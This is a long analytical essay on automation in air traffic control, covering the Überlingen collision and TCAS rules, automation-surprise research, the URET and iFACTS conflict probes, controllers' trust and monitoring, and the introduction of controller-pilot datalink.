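The controller had acted too late to preserve separation. At their planned speeds of 463 and 470 knots, the two jets were closing by about 11 nautical miles a minute and were 8 miles apart when he began to speak. The gap would fall below 5 miles in 16 seconds. His instruction took nearly eight seconds, which left the Tupolev about eight more to descend 1,000 feet, a descent that takes 30 seconds at 2,000 feet a minute.

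The controller still acted early enough that the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing had stayed level at 36,000 feet, as he thought it had. They collided at 34,890 feet, so the Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by then and would have passed underneath. But the Boeing's pilots were obeying TCAS and had begun descending shortly after he first spoke.

This resembles a cockpit surprise in most respects. A machine caused a change that the controller had not commanded, he had no display of it, and he kept acting on the earlier situation. But unlike a pilot who loses track of automation he is supervising, the controller was never responsible for supervising TCAS, and closer attention to his screen would not have shown him its instructions. He could have noticed the converging aircraft sooner, and a second controller or a working visual alert would have made that more likely.

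### Whose instruction prevails

The Tupolev's pilots had only seconds to choose between two contradictory instructions. Boy attributes the collision to wrong use of TCAS, but that description is too simple because the rules did not clearly define correct use. The BFU does list the crew's descent against the TCAS instruction as an immediate cause, but it also blames the published TCAS regulations and procedures, which it found were not standardised, were incomplete, and partly contradicted each other. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that ambiguous international rules had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret the required response differently.

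The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, tightened its rules in November 2003. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend at once, even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. When a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) states more bluntly that TCAS instructions must always take precedence over controllers' clearances.

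When TCAS and a controller give conflicting instructions, a firm rule to follow TCAS works better than asking each crew to judge which is right. TCAS can coordinate the two aircraft only if both crews follow it, and if one crew follows the controller instead, the aircraft may collide. Engineers also changed the TCAS software so that it reverses its instructions more reliably when one aircraft is moving the wrong way.

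Under the rule, the controller still depends on a report from pilots who are busy avoiding another aircraft. The Boeing's crew made their report 23 seconds after receiving the TCAS instruction to descend. Until the report arrives, the controller may in good faith keep issuing instructions that the pilots must ignore.

### Careless operators, poor design or ordinary sense-making

*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) used a single survey of 200 Dutch pilots to compare two of the explanations investigators can give when an operator misunderstands a machine.

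Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey extended the earlier research on complacency and trace automation surprises to too much trust in a reliable machine. Amy Rankin and colleagues instead start from the fact that people always interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation. Pilots fit new information into that understanding until the mismatch becomes too large, and then they revise it. On this view, surprise is a normal part of making sense of a complicated system and doesn't show that anyone was careless.

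De Boer and Dekker reasoned that if over-trust were the main cause, pilots should trust the automation much less after a surprise, should often need an alarm or a colleague to point it out, and should blame too much trust or poor situation awareness. The answers mostly went the other way:

- Of 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent reported no loss of trust at all, and only 9 per cent reported a large one.
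- Of the 176 who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89 per cent had noticed it themselves.
- Asked for causes, 63 per cent ticked a system malfunction, while only 38 pilots ticked too much trust and 25 ticked poor situation awareness.

De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sense-making model fits better, and that surprises reflect complex systems and interface design much more than poor individual performance.

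The evidence is weaker than De Boer and Dekker suggest. Pilots can't report a surprise that nobody noticed, and over-trust would matter most in those cases. People are also poor at reporting their own inattention, and De Boer and Dekker acknowledge the limits of self-reports. They interpret the most common answer, "system malfunction", as a sign that pilots did not understand the system, because real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft. This is plausible, but it counts the answer as support for their model even though the pilots reported a malfunction, not a misunderstanding.

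De Boer and Dekker's percentages for the causes of surprise do not all have the same base. They give too much trust as 12 per cent and lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems as 19 per cent. The 12 per cent is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots ticked, but the 63 per cent for malfunctions can only be a share of the 180 surprises. As a share of the surprises, too much trust is 21 per cent. If the 19 per cent is also a share of the surprises, pilots mentioned too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge, and this part of the comparison hardly favours either model.

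The two models can largely be reconciled. People hold on to an explanation until something clearly contradicts it, and the design of the display affects how soon that happens. At Strasbourg, the pilots had little reason to reconsider because the number they saw looked right, whereas –3300 would have looked wrong at once. If sense-making of this kind is normal, there is reason to blame the operator less and expect more of the designer. Over-trust may still explain why some operators do not look at a display that would have shown them their error.

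### When the tool has learned its rules

All the machines described so far followed rules that engineers had written. Newer tools learn from examples, and some recommend an action without carrying it out. No experiment described here compared how often or how operators were surprised by rule-based and learned tools, so what follows is inferred from how surprises arise.

Suppose a learned tool suggests turning the level aircraft in the crossing conflict between BAW123 and AEU666, after months of suggesting in every similar case that the climbing aircraft stop its climb. The cause may be a change in the wind, or an unimportant detail that happened to accompany turns in the examples the tool learned from. The controller has given no command that would explain the change and may see no reason for it on the display. As in the cockpit, the tool's behaviour changes without a command, and feedback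 about why is weak. The third cockpit condition, a gap in the operator's understanding, could be wider here because no manual can list all the circumstances in which the advice will change.

Software updates could make this worse. The 737-300 pilots had trouble with three versions of one program, and an engineer could have listed the differences on a page. When engineers retrain a learned tool, its advice may change in many small ways that nobody has listed.

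If the tool only recommends and the controller composes the clearance, mode error in the strict sense need not recur, because no setting gives the controller's input a second meaning. Unlike MCAS, the tool also cannot act by itself, so the controller can reject odd advice before it reaches an aircraft, given enough time to recognise that it is odd. But the simplest remedies are no longer available. Airbus could fix an ambiguous window by adding two digits because the system had two known modes, and a learned tool may have no such list of modes to display.

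The condition behind Überlingen arises whenever one person receives advice that another person directing the same aircraft can't see, however the tool works inside. Garib and colleagues built a simulator for testing assistants that warn of conflicts by combining speech recognition, cameras, aircraft positions and a language model. They say designers may send the warnings to the pilot, the controller or both. If only the pilot receives them, the controller may again give instructions for a situation that has already changed. Speed matters too. In early runs with aircraft in conflict on a runway, their example assistant took about 7.7 seconds on average to give its first warning, only slightly less than the Zurich controller took to speak his first instruction to the Tupolev.

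## From the 1990s: conflict probes and how controllers use them

Conflict prediction was the part of AERA that eventually reached controllers. In January 1996 the FAA began testing a conflict probe at its Indianapolis centre, the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), built by MITRE, which had also developed AERA. URET warned of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, ten times as far as the conflict alert, so a controller could in principle rearrange traffic long before a problem became urgent. That makes it a good test of the claim that decision support moves people towards strategic decisions.

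### How a probe predicts a conflict

The conflict alert assumes that each aircraft will keep moving as it is moving now. A probe also uses the route and altitudes in the aircraft's flight plan. *User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Benefits During Free Flight Phase 1* (Celio, Walker and McFarland, 2000) describes how MITRE's tool did this. URET calculated a trajectory for each flight, a predicted position and altitude for each moment. It used the flight plan and radar track from the centre's main computer, the performance of that type of aircraft, and the forecast wind and temperature. When the radar showed an aircraft flying or climbing faster or slower than predicted, URET adjusted the trajectory. It continually compared all the trajectories, and if two came too close, it displayed a warning in the sector that should deal with the problem.

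The controller could then try out a solution. Suppose URET warns that BAW123 will climb through AEU666's level when their tracks cross in 15 minutes. The controller enters a trial plan in which BAW123 stops at 33,000 feet. URET calculates the new trajectory and checks it against every other flight, without changing the real flight plan. The check may show that stopping the climb solves the conflict with AEU666 but creates another with an aircraft already at 33,000 feet, so the controller tries a turn instead. Once a trial plan is free of conflicts, the controller can send it to the main computer with a single action, but someone still has to radio the clearance to the pilot.

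URET therefore automated more of the analysis than the conflict alert did, but people still chose the solution. Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005) interviewed 21 people at two FAA sites for *Adaptation and adoption of technologies* and found that URET's intended use had changed during development, from automation with minimal human intervention to an interactive tool for the planning controller.

In Britain, NATS introduced a similar tool, iFACTS, at its Swanwick centre at the end of 2011. FlightGlobal's *NATS demonstrates support system that can check for potential conflicts* had given the winter of 2008–9 as the starting date. iFACTS looks up to 18 minutes ahead. According to NATS's *Automation and ATC* (2015), controllers can use it to explore a change of level, heading or speed before they instruct the aircraft. A long look-ahead therefore does not by itself make a decision strategic, since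 the controller may be about to carry it out.

### Why looking further ahead costs accuracy

No probe can predict an aircraft's ground speed exactly. Hunt (2013), in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*, gives wind forecast errors as one reason. An error of 24 knots, the 5 per cent from the earlier wind example, puts the predicted position off by 0.8 nautical miles after 2 minutes and by 8 after 20.

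To avoid missing real conflicts, a designer has to add a margin to the 5 miles. Suppose two aircraft are on tracks that cross at a right angle, and one aircraft may be up to 24 knots faster or slower than predicted. After 20 minutes, its position could be wrong by up to 8 miles. An error in its position changes the pair's closest approach by the error divided by the square root of two, which here is up to 5.7 miles. The probe therefore has to warn about every pair that it expects to pass within 10.7 miles. If pairs of aircraft are spread evenly over all passing distances, only about 47% of those warnings will be about a real conflict.

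| Minutes ahead | Error in position (nautical miles) | Warn if predicted gap is below | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 22% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 36% |
| 20 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 53% |

Real probes are subject to other errors besides this one. Climbs are particularly hard to predict because they depend on the aircraft's weight, among other things. If an aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet a minute instead of an expected 2,500, after five minutes it will be 5,000 feet below its predicted altitude, which is five times the usual minimum vertical separation.

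URET's designers dealt with uncertainty partly by showing it to controllers. The National Research Council explained in 1998 that a red code marked a likely conflict and an amber code a possible one. The designers also had URET delay the doubtful warnings. According to Celio and colleagues, it showed the most likely conflicts 20 minutes ahead and the least likely only about 10 minutes ahead. This delay reduces false warnings but leaves controllers less time to plan.

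### What URET changed in service

URET displayed its warnings to the planning controller, who could suggest a solution to the radar controller. The National Research Council thought this might shift control of the traffic from the radar controller to the planner. It could imagine the radar controller doing little except carrying out the planner's suggestions, which would make the planner's work more strategic and the radar controller's less interesting.

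In an early trial at Indianapolis, four teams of three controllers worked with URET after 16 hours of training. They gave aircraft fewer instructions and did not lose separation. The National Research Council attributed this to URET's better predictions, which often showed that two aircraft would pass safely when an unaided controller would have moved one of them to be sure. However, the third member of each team operated the tool and advised the other two, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra person.

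A European trial in 1995 had less favourable results for workload. Thirty-two controllers from eight air traffic organisations tried experimental planning tools, including one that displayed conflicts as coloured zones to steer around. Their ratings suggested that the tools moved work from the radar controller to the planner but increased their combined workload. The trial also did not show the improvement in situation awareness that the researchers expected.

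The FAA had the production version of URET working at six centres by April 2002, according to MITRE, and later extended it to all 20. Its successor is EDST, which is mentioned in today's list of planners' duties.

Aviation Today's *PARR Resolving Problems Strategically* (2003) reported studies in which airlines saved roughly $18 million a year from more direct routes and the removal of some altitude restrictions at Indianapolis and Memphis. The magazine presented URET as support for a shift from tactical to strategic control, but the savings show only that aircraft flew better routes. The organisation decides whether to remove a standing altitude restriction, and removing one may leave controllers with more conflicts to solve individually.

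In 2004, Corker and colleagues observed how 192 controllers at four centres used URET. They watched for more than 48 hours, in sectors that handled between 12 and 68 aircraft an hour. URET produced an average of 8 to 24 warnings an hour, which would be roughly 380 to 1,150 over 48 hours. The controllers used URET to examine eight of them. Evaluating routes on the controllers' own initiative was supposed to be one of URET's main uses, but they did this 24 times, or about once every two hours. The observers never saw a controller working a sector alone do it.

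Controllers reported that too many warnings were false, especially where many aircraft were changing altitude. Temporary turns also caused false warnings. When controllers turn an aircraft off its route for a few minutes, they plan to turn it back before it conflicts with another, but they may not enter that plan in the computer. URET then warns of conflicts they already intend to prevent. Heavy traffic requires more of these turns, so the warnings became less reliable just as controllers got busier. Wiener had called cockpit automation clumsy for a similar reason.

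MITRE gave a quite different account of false alerts. Celio and colleagues wrote that controllers at Indianapolis and Memphis did not consider them a main concern, because false alerts made up less than 1 per cent of the problem reports controllers filed. Missed alerts made up about 10 per cent, or just over 80 reports, which implies fewer than about eight reports of false alerts. This is poor evidence that false alerts were rare, because a controller who routinely ignores a warning has little reason to report it. The tool may also have performed better at its two original sites. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1998) assessed the prototype's error rates using FAA and MITRE data that GAO had not independently verified, and noted that there were no clear standards for evaluating such prototypes.

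The warnings could have been valuable if controllers had used them. When Celio and colleagues tested URET on 21 past losses of separation for which the main computer had reliable data, it gave an average of 7 minutes' warning. They also cited an investigation of 85 such errors at the Atlanta centre in which 73 per cent of the controllers had not noticed the problem developing.

Corker and colleagues found no systematic trend in losses of separation as four centres introduced URET. The centres reported 177 in 2001 and 168 in 2002. The 2002 reports attributed 46 of the 168 to URET, but those attributions are hard to interpret because controllers who had made a mistake had a reason to mention the tool. The FAA had agreed with their union to give them limited immunity for errors while they were learning to use it.

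### Removing the paper strips

Controllers used URET's list of flights, which replaced the paper strips, more than any other part of the system. Indianapolis and Memphis had found that they could not reasonably keep both the strips and the list, because updating the strips as well as the computer added work and the two could disagree.

Many people worried about what controllers would lose by giving up paper strips. David Hopkin, a British psychologist who specialised in air traffic control, argued that handling strips helped controllers understand and remember the traffic. On this view, a controller who writes a new altitude on a strip, or pulls it out of line as a reminder, thinks about that flight in a way that someone reading an updated list does not. The clerical work that engineers wanted to remove may therefore have helped controllers maintain their mental picture of the traffic.

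Experiments gave this argument little support. In one simulation that Celio and colleagues summarise, controllers whose use of strips was severely restricted performed as well as those who used them normally. In another, controllers without strips asked for flight details four times as often but spent more time watching the radar display. The work saved appeared to outweigh any harm to memory.

These results show that experienced controllers can manage for a while without strips. They are weaker evidence about controllers who have never used strips, because the participants may have developed their mental habits while working with paper. They also do not show that any particular electronic list is a good replacement.

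URET's list had problems of its own. If controllers positioned flights by hand, as they had with strips, the work increased with the traffic. If they let the computer do it, an entry could move while they were looking elsewhere, and they had to find it again. About half of the controllers whom Corker and colleagues observed sorted the list by flight identity instead. This made a flight easy to find but grouped each airline's flights together, so controllers could confuse them. Difficulty finding information was the most common problem in the errors that controllers blamed on URET. Different parts of Corker and colleagues' report put its share at 40 to 48 per cent.

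The electronic system also made it easier to forget to speak to the pilot. A radar controller could choose a new altitude from a menu beside the aircraft's label, and the main computer would treat the clearance as complete. In 48 hours, the observers saw this happen three times when nobody had told the pilot. The computer's record was then wrong, and the planning controller had no easy way to notice. A controller can make the same mistake with a pencil, but Corker and colleagues thought the interface made it much more likely because closing the menu made the job seem finished.

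Paper strips had also been a separate record, which helped controllers at Indianapolis when their computer failed. An electronic list that depends on the same computer as the other displays can't provide this protection. The National Research Council therefore recommended that any replacement for paper make up for the lost redundancy, support the thinking that controllers did with strips, and make data entry quick and simple.

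The largest change was in staffing. Without strips to manage, one person could run a sector alone for longer. Corker and colleagues saw fewer two-person sectors than they expected, and controllers kept working alone in heavier traffic. The investigators' analysis of past errors suggested that errors were more likely with one controller than with two, but they did not establish why.

This helps explain why controllers so rarely used URET to plan. MITRE had expected that relief from routine work would give the planner time for strategic work. Instead, supervisors could often do without the planner, so much of the labour URET saved went into running sectors with fewer people. The remaining controller had to talk to the pilots and manage the next few minutes of traffic.

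### How iFACTS handles the controller's intentions

iFACTS also came with electronic strips. FlightGlobal explained before its introduction that the system would compare each flight with its plan or with the latest clearance that the controller had entered. This should avoid some of URET's false warnings, because a computer that knows about a turn does not have to predict from an outdated plan. It should also reveal a clearance that a controller entered but never spoke, since the aircraft would fail to follow it. Both benefits depend on controllers making the entries promptly, even when they are busy.

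NATS says that controllers used to hold a mental picture of the traffic with the help of paper strips, and that their job is now much more about "making planned decisions". It also says that iFACTS increased capacity and reduced delays, and that safety improved significantly in the first year. NATS developed and operates the system, and it gives no figures for these claims. The claims do not show how much earlier controllers now act, so "planned" may only mean that they check a clearance before issuing it.

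### Controllers as monitors

Controllers who ignored most of URET's warnings were not relying on it too much, but controllers might rely too much on a more accurate tool. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman studied this possibility with professional controllers, whereas most earlier experiments on monitoring had used students or other volunteers.

In a 2001 experiment, controllers handled simulated traffic in two ways. In one, they actively directed the aircraft. In the other, they only monitored similar traffic and reported conflicts, as they might under "free flight", a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and keep a safe distance from other aircraft themselves. Controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored, and also when traffic was heavy rather than moderate.

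The result supports the warning about monitoring from Fitts's group 50 years earlier, and suggests that professional skill does not remove the problem.

In later experiments, reported in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman added a decision aid that warned of conflicts. Experienced controllers again handled simulated free-flight traffic, with and without the aid. When the aid worked reliably, they detected conflicts better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid failed to warn of a particular conflict, and controllers were more likely to detect that conflict when they had no aid. Eye-movement recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less, which may explain why they missed it.

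The controllers in the conflict-alert study had behaved differently, often acting before the alert appeared. The tools differed in how far ahead they predicted conflicts. Controllers cannot work comfortably if they wait for a two-minute warning, but they can wait for one that comes much earlier. The controllers in the simulator were also not responsible for real aircraft, which may have made them more willing to trust the aid.

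General Aviation News (2009) describes a related experiment by Arathi Sethumadhavan, who trained 72 people on a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. After the automation failed, participants who had used more automation were less able to detect impending collisions. The experiment is weaker evidence about professionals because it used a simple simulator and newly trained participants, but its result agrees with Metzger and Parasuraman's.

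In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They compared the experiments by degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a function or takes on a later one, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. With more automation, people and machines together performed better while the automation worked, and workload tended to fall. But people had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

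On this evidence, a probe that only predicts conflicts should be safer than one that also recommends solutions. However, controllers can still lose track of the traffic when they delegate only the search for conflicts. In the 2005 experiment, controllers missed a conflict even though their aid only helped them find conflicts.

The pattern may also not apply as well outside the laboratory, since Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models predict performance in realistic settings. Working controllers have training, colleagues and years of experience with a tool, any of which might reduce the harm. But failures are rarer at work than in experiments, which could make them harder to notice.

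### How far to automate each function

The National Research Council had already recommended different limits for different functions in 1998:

- **Information:** designers should automate the collection, combination and presentation of information to a high level, provided the system is reliable.
- **Decisions:** they can automate a high proportion of decisions that involve little uncertainty and risk. For riskier or less certain decisions, the computer should go no further than suggesting a preferred option.
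- **Actions:** when a computer narrows the choice to one or a few options, the controller should carry out the chosen one by hand or voice, because this encourages a review of the recommendation.

Under this advice, passing a flight's details to the next sector would suit full automation. For the conflict between BAW123 and AEU666, a computer could predict the closest approach and recommend stopping the climb, but the controller would decide and speak the clearance. The Council wanted designers who planned to go further to show how they would prevent the loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork. It also advised that recovery from a failure should not depend on skills that are likely to fade.

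The advice fits the later meta-analysis well, since both treat action selection as the point where more caution is needed. But the Council was somewhat too confident about probes. It saw no likelihood that controllers would over-trust URET's solutions, because URET did not propose any. The 2005 experiment shows that controllers could still over-trust a tool by assuming that no warning meant no conflict.

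Asking the controller to speak each clearance also gives only partial protection. A controller can read out a recommendation without thinking about it, particularly if the previous hundred were correct. If the controller does review each one properly, capacity is limited in the same way as under RAND's shared control.

The Council was more cautious about probe failures. By the time a probe failed, it might have allowed traffic to become denser and more complicated, while a planner's decisions had left the radar controller understanding that traffic less well. The Council therefore recommended simulations to find out how complex the traffic would become, and wanted every controller on a team to know about route changes made with the tool.

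### Learning where a tool is unreliable

Experiments usually introduce people to an unfamiliar tool and then make it fail, whereas controllers at work may use the same tool for years. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how British controllers come to trust their tools, as part of Project Bluebird, which is developing AI agents for air traffic control. They observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also talked to 12 controllers and to instructors at a training college, for an average of about an hour each.

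One controller said that when an aircraft needed to climb, a tool could overload its user with possible conflicts, "at least half" of which were never real. The controller had to get good at picking out the real ones. Another said that 90 per cent of what a tool did was "spot on", but watched it more carefully in situations where it had caused trouble before. Both estimates could be true of the same tool, because the first is a share of its warnings and the second a share of everything it did.

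Controllers trust a tool more in some situations than in others, and they adjust their view with experience. Procter and Rouncefield use the word "contours" for this uneven trust. Controllers also learn from colleagues. One controller described watching which levels and shortcuts other people used and discussing why. Controllers who regularly work the same shifts can develop their own ways of using a tool, so two groups may treat the same warning differently.

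Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool does not have to be perfect to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise when not to rely on it. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that a single false warning destroys trust. It may also explain how controllers cope with a probe that predicts climbs poorly, since they know which warnings to question and do not have to distrust them all.

Interviews with 12 controllers can show that this kind of knowledge exists, what it consists of and how people pass it on. An experiment with a fixed error rate would probably miss most of this. Interviews can't show how common the knowledge is or whether it is correct. The controllers' percentages are impressions that nobody compared with a record of the tool's warnings. A sample of 12 can also easily miss a problem that affects only a minority of controllers. Even if the 12 had been chosen at random,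 there would have been a 28 per cent chance that none of them had a difficulty that affected one controller in ten.

Experience also helps controllers more with false warnings than with missed conflicts. A false warning appears on the screen, and the controller soon finds out that it was false. If this happens whenever an aircraft climbs, controllers will notice and tell their colleagues. They learn of a missed conflict only if they find it themselves or the aircraft come too close. In Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment, the aid missed a conflict, and the controllers had had no opportunity to learn that it would fail in that situation. NATS says it is working with European partners to make the conflicts it displays more accurate. That should mean fewer false warnings, but controllers who see fewer errors will also have fewer chances to learn where the remaining ones occur.

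## From the 1990s: datalink in place of voice instructions

A conflict probe can warn of a conflict 20 minutes ahead, but somebody still has to tell the pilot what to do. Controllers have mostly done this by radio. In 1998 the National Research Council described controllers sharing a single channel with up to 20 or 25 aircraft. Only one person can usefully talk at a time, so the others wait. The Council cited an analysis estimating that these waits cost airlines more than $300 million a year.

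Datalink, or controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), replaces some spoken exchanges between controllers and pilots with text messages. The FAA began a research programme in 1988 and introduced datalink at airport towers in 2016, initially for departure clearances. It then extended the service to en-route centres.

### One clearance by voice and by text

L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026), which the FAA's datalink contractor writes for airlines, gives the example of a flight from Atlanta to Los Angeles that needs a new route. The route starts at a point 64 nautical miles from a radio beacon and continues through eight more names and codes, including HLYWD1, an arrival procedure for Los Angeles. The controller can deliver it in either of two ways:

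| Step | By voice | By datalink |
|---|---|---|
| Compose | Controller reads the route off the screen | Controller selects the route on the screen |
| Send | Controller waits for a free channel and speaks | Controller presses a button |
| Receive | Pilot listens and writes the route down | An alert sounds and the text stays on a display |
| Reply | Pilot reads the route back and the controller checks it | Pilot selects WILCO (will comply), UNABLE or STANDBY |
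| Load | Pilot types the route into the flight management system | Pilot presses LOAD and checks the result |

L3Harris tells crews to load and check a datalink route before they reply, which reverses the last two steps.

The National Research Council reviewed studies that timed datalink and voice exchanges. In early simulations, the time from the start of the controller's message to the pilot's acknowledgement was about 20 seconds by datalink and about 10 seconds by voice. In later FAA simulations, the datalink time was about 15 seconds. Pilots responded about equally fast on both channels, so most of the extra time probably went into entering the message and passing it through the system. Controllers took about 3 seconds longer to answer a pilot's request when they read it than when they heard it. Datalink could be faster for a route as long as the one to Los Angeles, because by voice the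 controller has to say the whole route and then listen to the pilot read it back.

Ten seconds hardly matter for a conflict 15 minutes away, but two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each get 2.7 nautical miles closer in that time, more than half the 5-mile minimum separation. In the earlier example of a controller taking over from a failed computer, the conflict alert left nine seconds to spare, which a slower channel would have used up.

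The averages also don't show how slow some replies were. In one simulation, pilots were more likely to do other tasks before answering a message when it came by datalink. This is convenient for a crew in the middle of a checklist, but dangerous if the message tells them to turn urgently. Text also can't convey the urgency in a controller's voice. For these reasons, researchers had largely agreed by 1998 on datalink for routine messages and voice for unusual ones. L3Harris still tells pilots to ask by voice if they need to avoid weather quickly.

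### Different errors on each channel

Pilots and controllers tend to hear what they expect on the radio, so when a pilot reads back the wrong altitude, the controller may hear the right one. *ATCion* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that miscommunication occurs about once an hour on each radio frequency in busy areas. A 1993 analysis suggested that datalink could prevent about 45 per cent of communication errors between ground and air, because the text arrives exactly as the controller sent it and stays available.

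However, a WILCO shows only that the pilot selected it, so the controller loses the readback's check on what the pilot understood. Pilots do not have to read datalink clearances back by voice unless the controller asks, according to ALPA's *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, guidance from an American pilots' union. The National Research Council had warned that a pilot might accept a message without fully considering what it meant, and noted that nobody had examined this.

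Something similar happened at Gander, the Canadian centre that clears many flights across the North Atlantic. In December 2024 it began using datalink to send new routes to flights that it could not clear as planned. The FAA's *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks*, a notice to airlines from January 2026, reports that some crews loaded the new route late or incorrectly, or misread the standard wording. "CLEARED TO" a point "VIA ROUTE CLEARANCE" means that the crew should fly a new route to that point, but some crews took it as permission to fly straight there. Others took "CLEARED ROUTE CLEARANCE" to mean that Gander had approved their original plan.

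About five minutes after a crew accepted a route, Gander sent a message asking them to confirm their assigned route, which should have caught these mistakes. But some crews answered before they had loaded all of the new route. This set off alerts that the aircraft was not conforming to its clearance, which took up controllers' time. In May 2025 Gander's domestic controllers went back to giving route changes by voice. *Gander's Bringing Back CPDLC Oceanic Reroutes* (Shieff, 2026) reported that datalink routes would return for eastbound flights on 2 July 2026, because crews can load them directly into the flight management system.

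When a pilot requests a change by datalink and gets no answer within seven and a half minutes, some Airbus aircraft alternate between displaying "REMINDER" and "NO ATC REPLY". According to L3Harris, American crews have also mistaken this for approval and changed their path without a clearance.

Loading can also fail after the crew has understood the message. Navigation databases contain different points with the same name, and some flight management systems pick the wrong one. On some aircraft, the LOAD button leaves out the arrival procedure, so in the Los Angeles example the crew would have to load HLYWD1 by hand.

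### Less talking, and slightly shorter flights

Simulations in the early 1990s found that controllers who had both voice and datalink handled traffic as efficiently as those with voice alone and used fewer voice messages. The total number of messages also fell, partly because people had to repeat themselves less often.

Later FAA simulations found better traffic flow and shorter delays with datalink, but the comparison was poor. The most detailed studies compared simulated traffic using datalink with earlier live traffic using voice, so the controllers and their working conditions also differed. The studies had no workload measurements for the live traffic, so they can't show whether datalink made the controllers' work easier.

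Workload seems to depend heavily on interface design. Typing a long message takes much more effort than saying it. In a European simulation, letting controllers choose ready-made messages from menus with a mouse reduced several measures of their workload.

The best operational figures come from the NextGen Advisory Committee's *En Route Data Communications* (2024), a study by a team that included the FAA, airlines, unions, MITRE and L3Harris. The team used a regression model on flights from January 2023 to June 2024 between cities where controllers had sent new routes by datalink, excluding the 40 nautical miles around each airport. Flights rerouted by datalink saved 0.8 to 1.4 nautical miles. The middle of that range, 1.1 nautical miles, takes about 10 seconds to fly.

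The team expected some saving because a crew that receives and loads a shorter route sooner can turn onto it sooner. But controllers were not assigned at random to use datalink or voice, and they may have chosen datalink when there was less pressure or the route was harder to read out. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because if datalink frees the radio, flights rerouted by voice may get their new routes sooner too. Airlines that answered an accompanying survey valued the loadable routes but complained of technical problems and said datalink could be time-consuming.

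### What the radio also provided

Pilots on a shared channel overhear the controller's conversations with other aircraft, which aviation researchers call the party line. A crew that hears the aircraft ahead report turbulence can prepare for it. In at least one case, a pilot avoided a collision partly because of knowing about the other aircraft from the party line. With datalink, each message goes to one aircraft. By 1998, simulations had not found any harm from losing the party line, but the National Research Council still recommended keeping a way to share critical information such as hazardous weather.

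Reading a message also takes a pilot's eyes off the flight instruments and the view outside. Airline crews divide the work so that one pilot flies and the other handles messages, but the flying pilot may still look down to check the text. Controllers have a milder version of this problem when they look away from the radar display. In one study, having a synthetic voice read the message aloud as well reduced the time the flying pilot spent looking down.

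Another approach is to keep the controller's voice and add a visual record. Lyu and colleagues tested this with 12 participants who flew approaches and landings in virtual reality with audio alone, audio plus text, or audio plus icons. Icons made readbacks more accurate and reduced memory load without making participants fly worse. The study was small, but it covered the busy phases of flight for which datalink is too slow.

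Instructions sent by datalink and by radio can also contradict each other. Suppose a controller clears BAW123 by datalink to climb to 36,000 feet, and the crew replies STANDBY. Another aircraft, AEU666, then becomes a potential conflict, so the controller tells BAW123 by radio to stop at 33,000 feet. The datalink message is still open on the crew's display, and if they accept it a minute later, they may climb through AEU666's level. The controller therefore has to remember which datalink messages are unanswered as well as what everyone has said by radio.

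L3Harris attributes about 25 per cent of datalink issues to crews who fail to respond to certain messages. The controller then has to call them by radio, so the exchange takes more work than a radio call alone would have.

### Datalink in service in 2025 and 2026

The FAA brought datalink to its en-route centres late. It had planned initial services at all 20 by September 2021, but GAO reported that eight were still incomplete in August 2023. All 20 offered datalink round the clock by late March 2025, according to L3Harris' *Data Comm Operator Weekly Newsletter* (2025). The FAA's *NextGen Final Report 2025* (2025) counts 68 commercial operators and more than 8,000 equipped aircraft using the en-route service.

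However, some centres could not use every message. In March 2025, New York, Washington and Boston had turned off all datalink messages about routes. In June 2026 these messages were off at New York and Washington, and L3Harris said only that a fix was due that year. By August, Washington was due to resume sending routes on the 24th, while New York had no date. These centres had datalink but lacked the messages that produced the savings in the 2024 study. According to that study, the FAA expected to finish adding the full set of messages, including holding instructions, at the end of 2027.

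Aircraft software causes some of the failures. The FAA's *En-Route CPDLC Participation List* (2026) describes one on certain Boeing 737s. When an aircraft leaves a centre's airspace, the controller can send a message that tells the pilot to contact the next controller and ends the datalink session. If an earlier message is still open in the cockpit, the flight management system ends the session but cancels the contact instruction without showing it to the pilot. The crew can then stay on the old frequency without knowing they missed an instruction.

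Connections also fail. If four messages in a row fail to reach an aircraft, the American system ends its session and the crew goes back to voice. Some centres still put the aircraft on a list that temporarily blocks it from logging on again. A controller may therefore have to handle aircraft that have datalink, aircraft that never had it, and aircraft that have just lost it.

European networks have also had trouble with lost connections. An undated item in Aviation Tech Today reported that losses had fallen in one August to their lowest number since the ground stations came into use, but this is not evidence of how well the network worked in 2025 or 2026.

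### Where the saved time went

Datalink automates the delivery of decisions that the controller still makes. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, this is action implementation, and the National Research Council likewise listed datalink under transmitting information, separately from planning and resolving conflicts. Datalink could therefore make controllers more strategic only indirectly, by giving them time that they then spend on planning.

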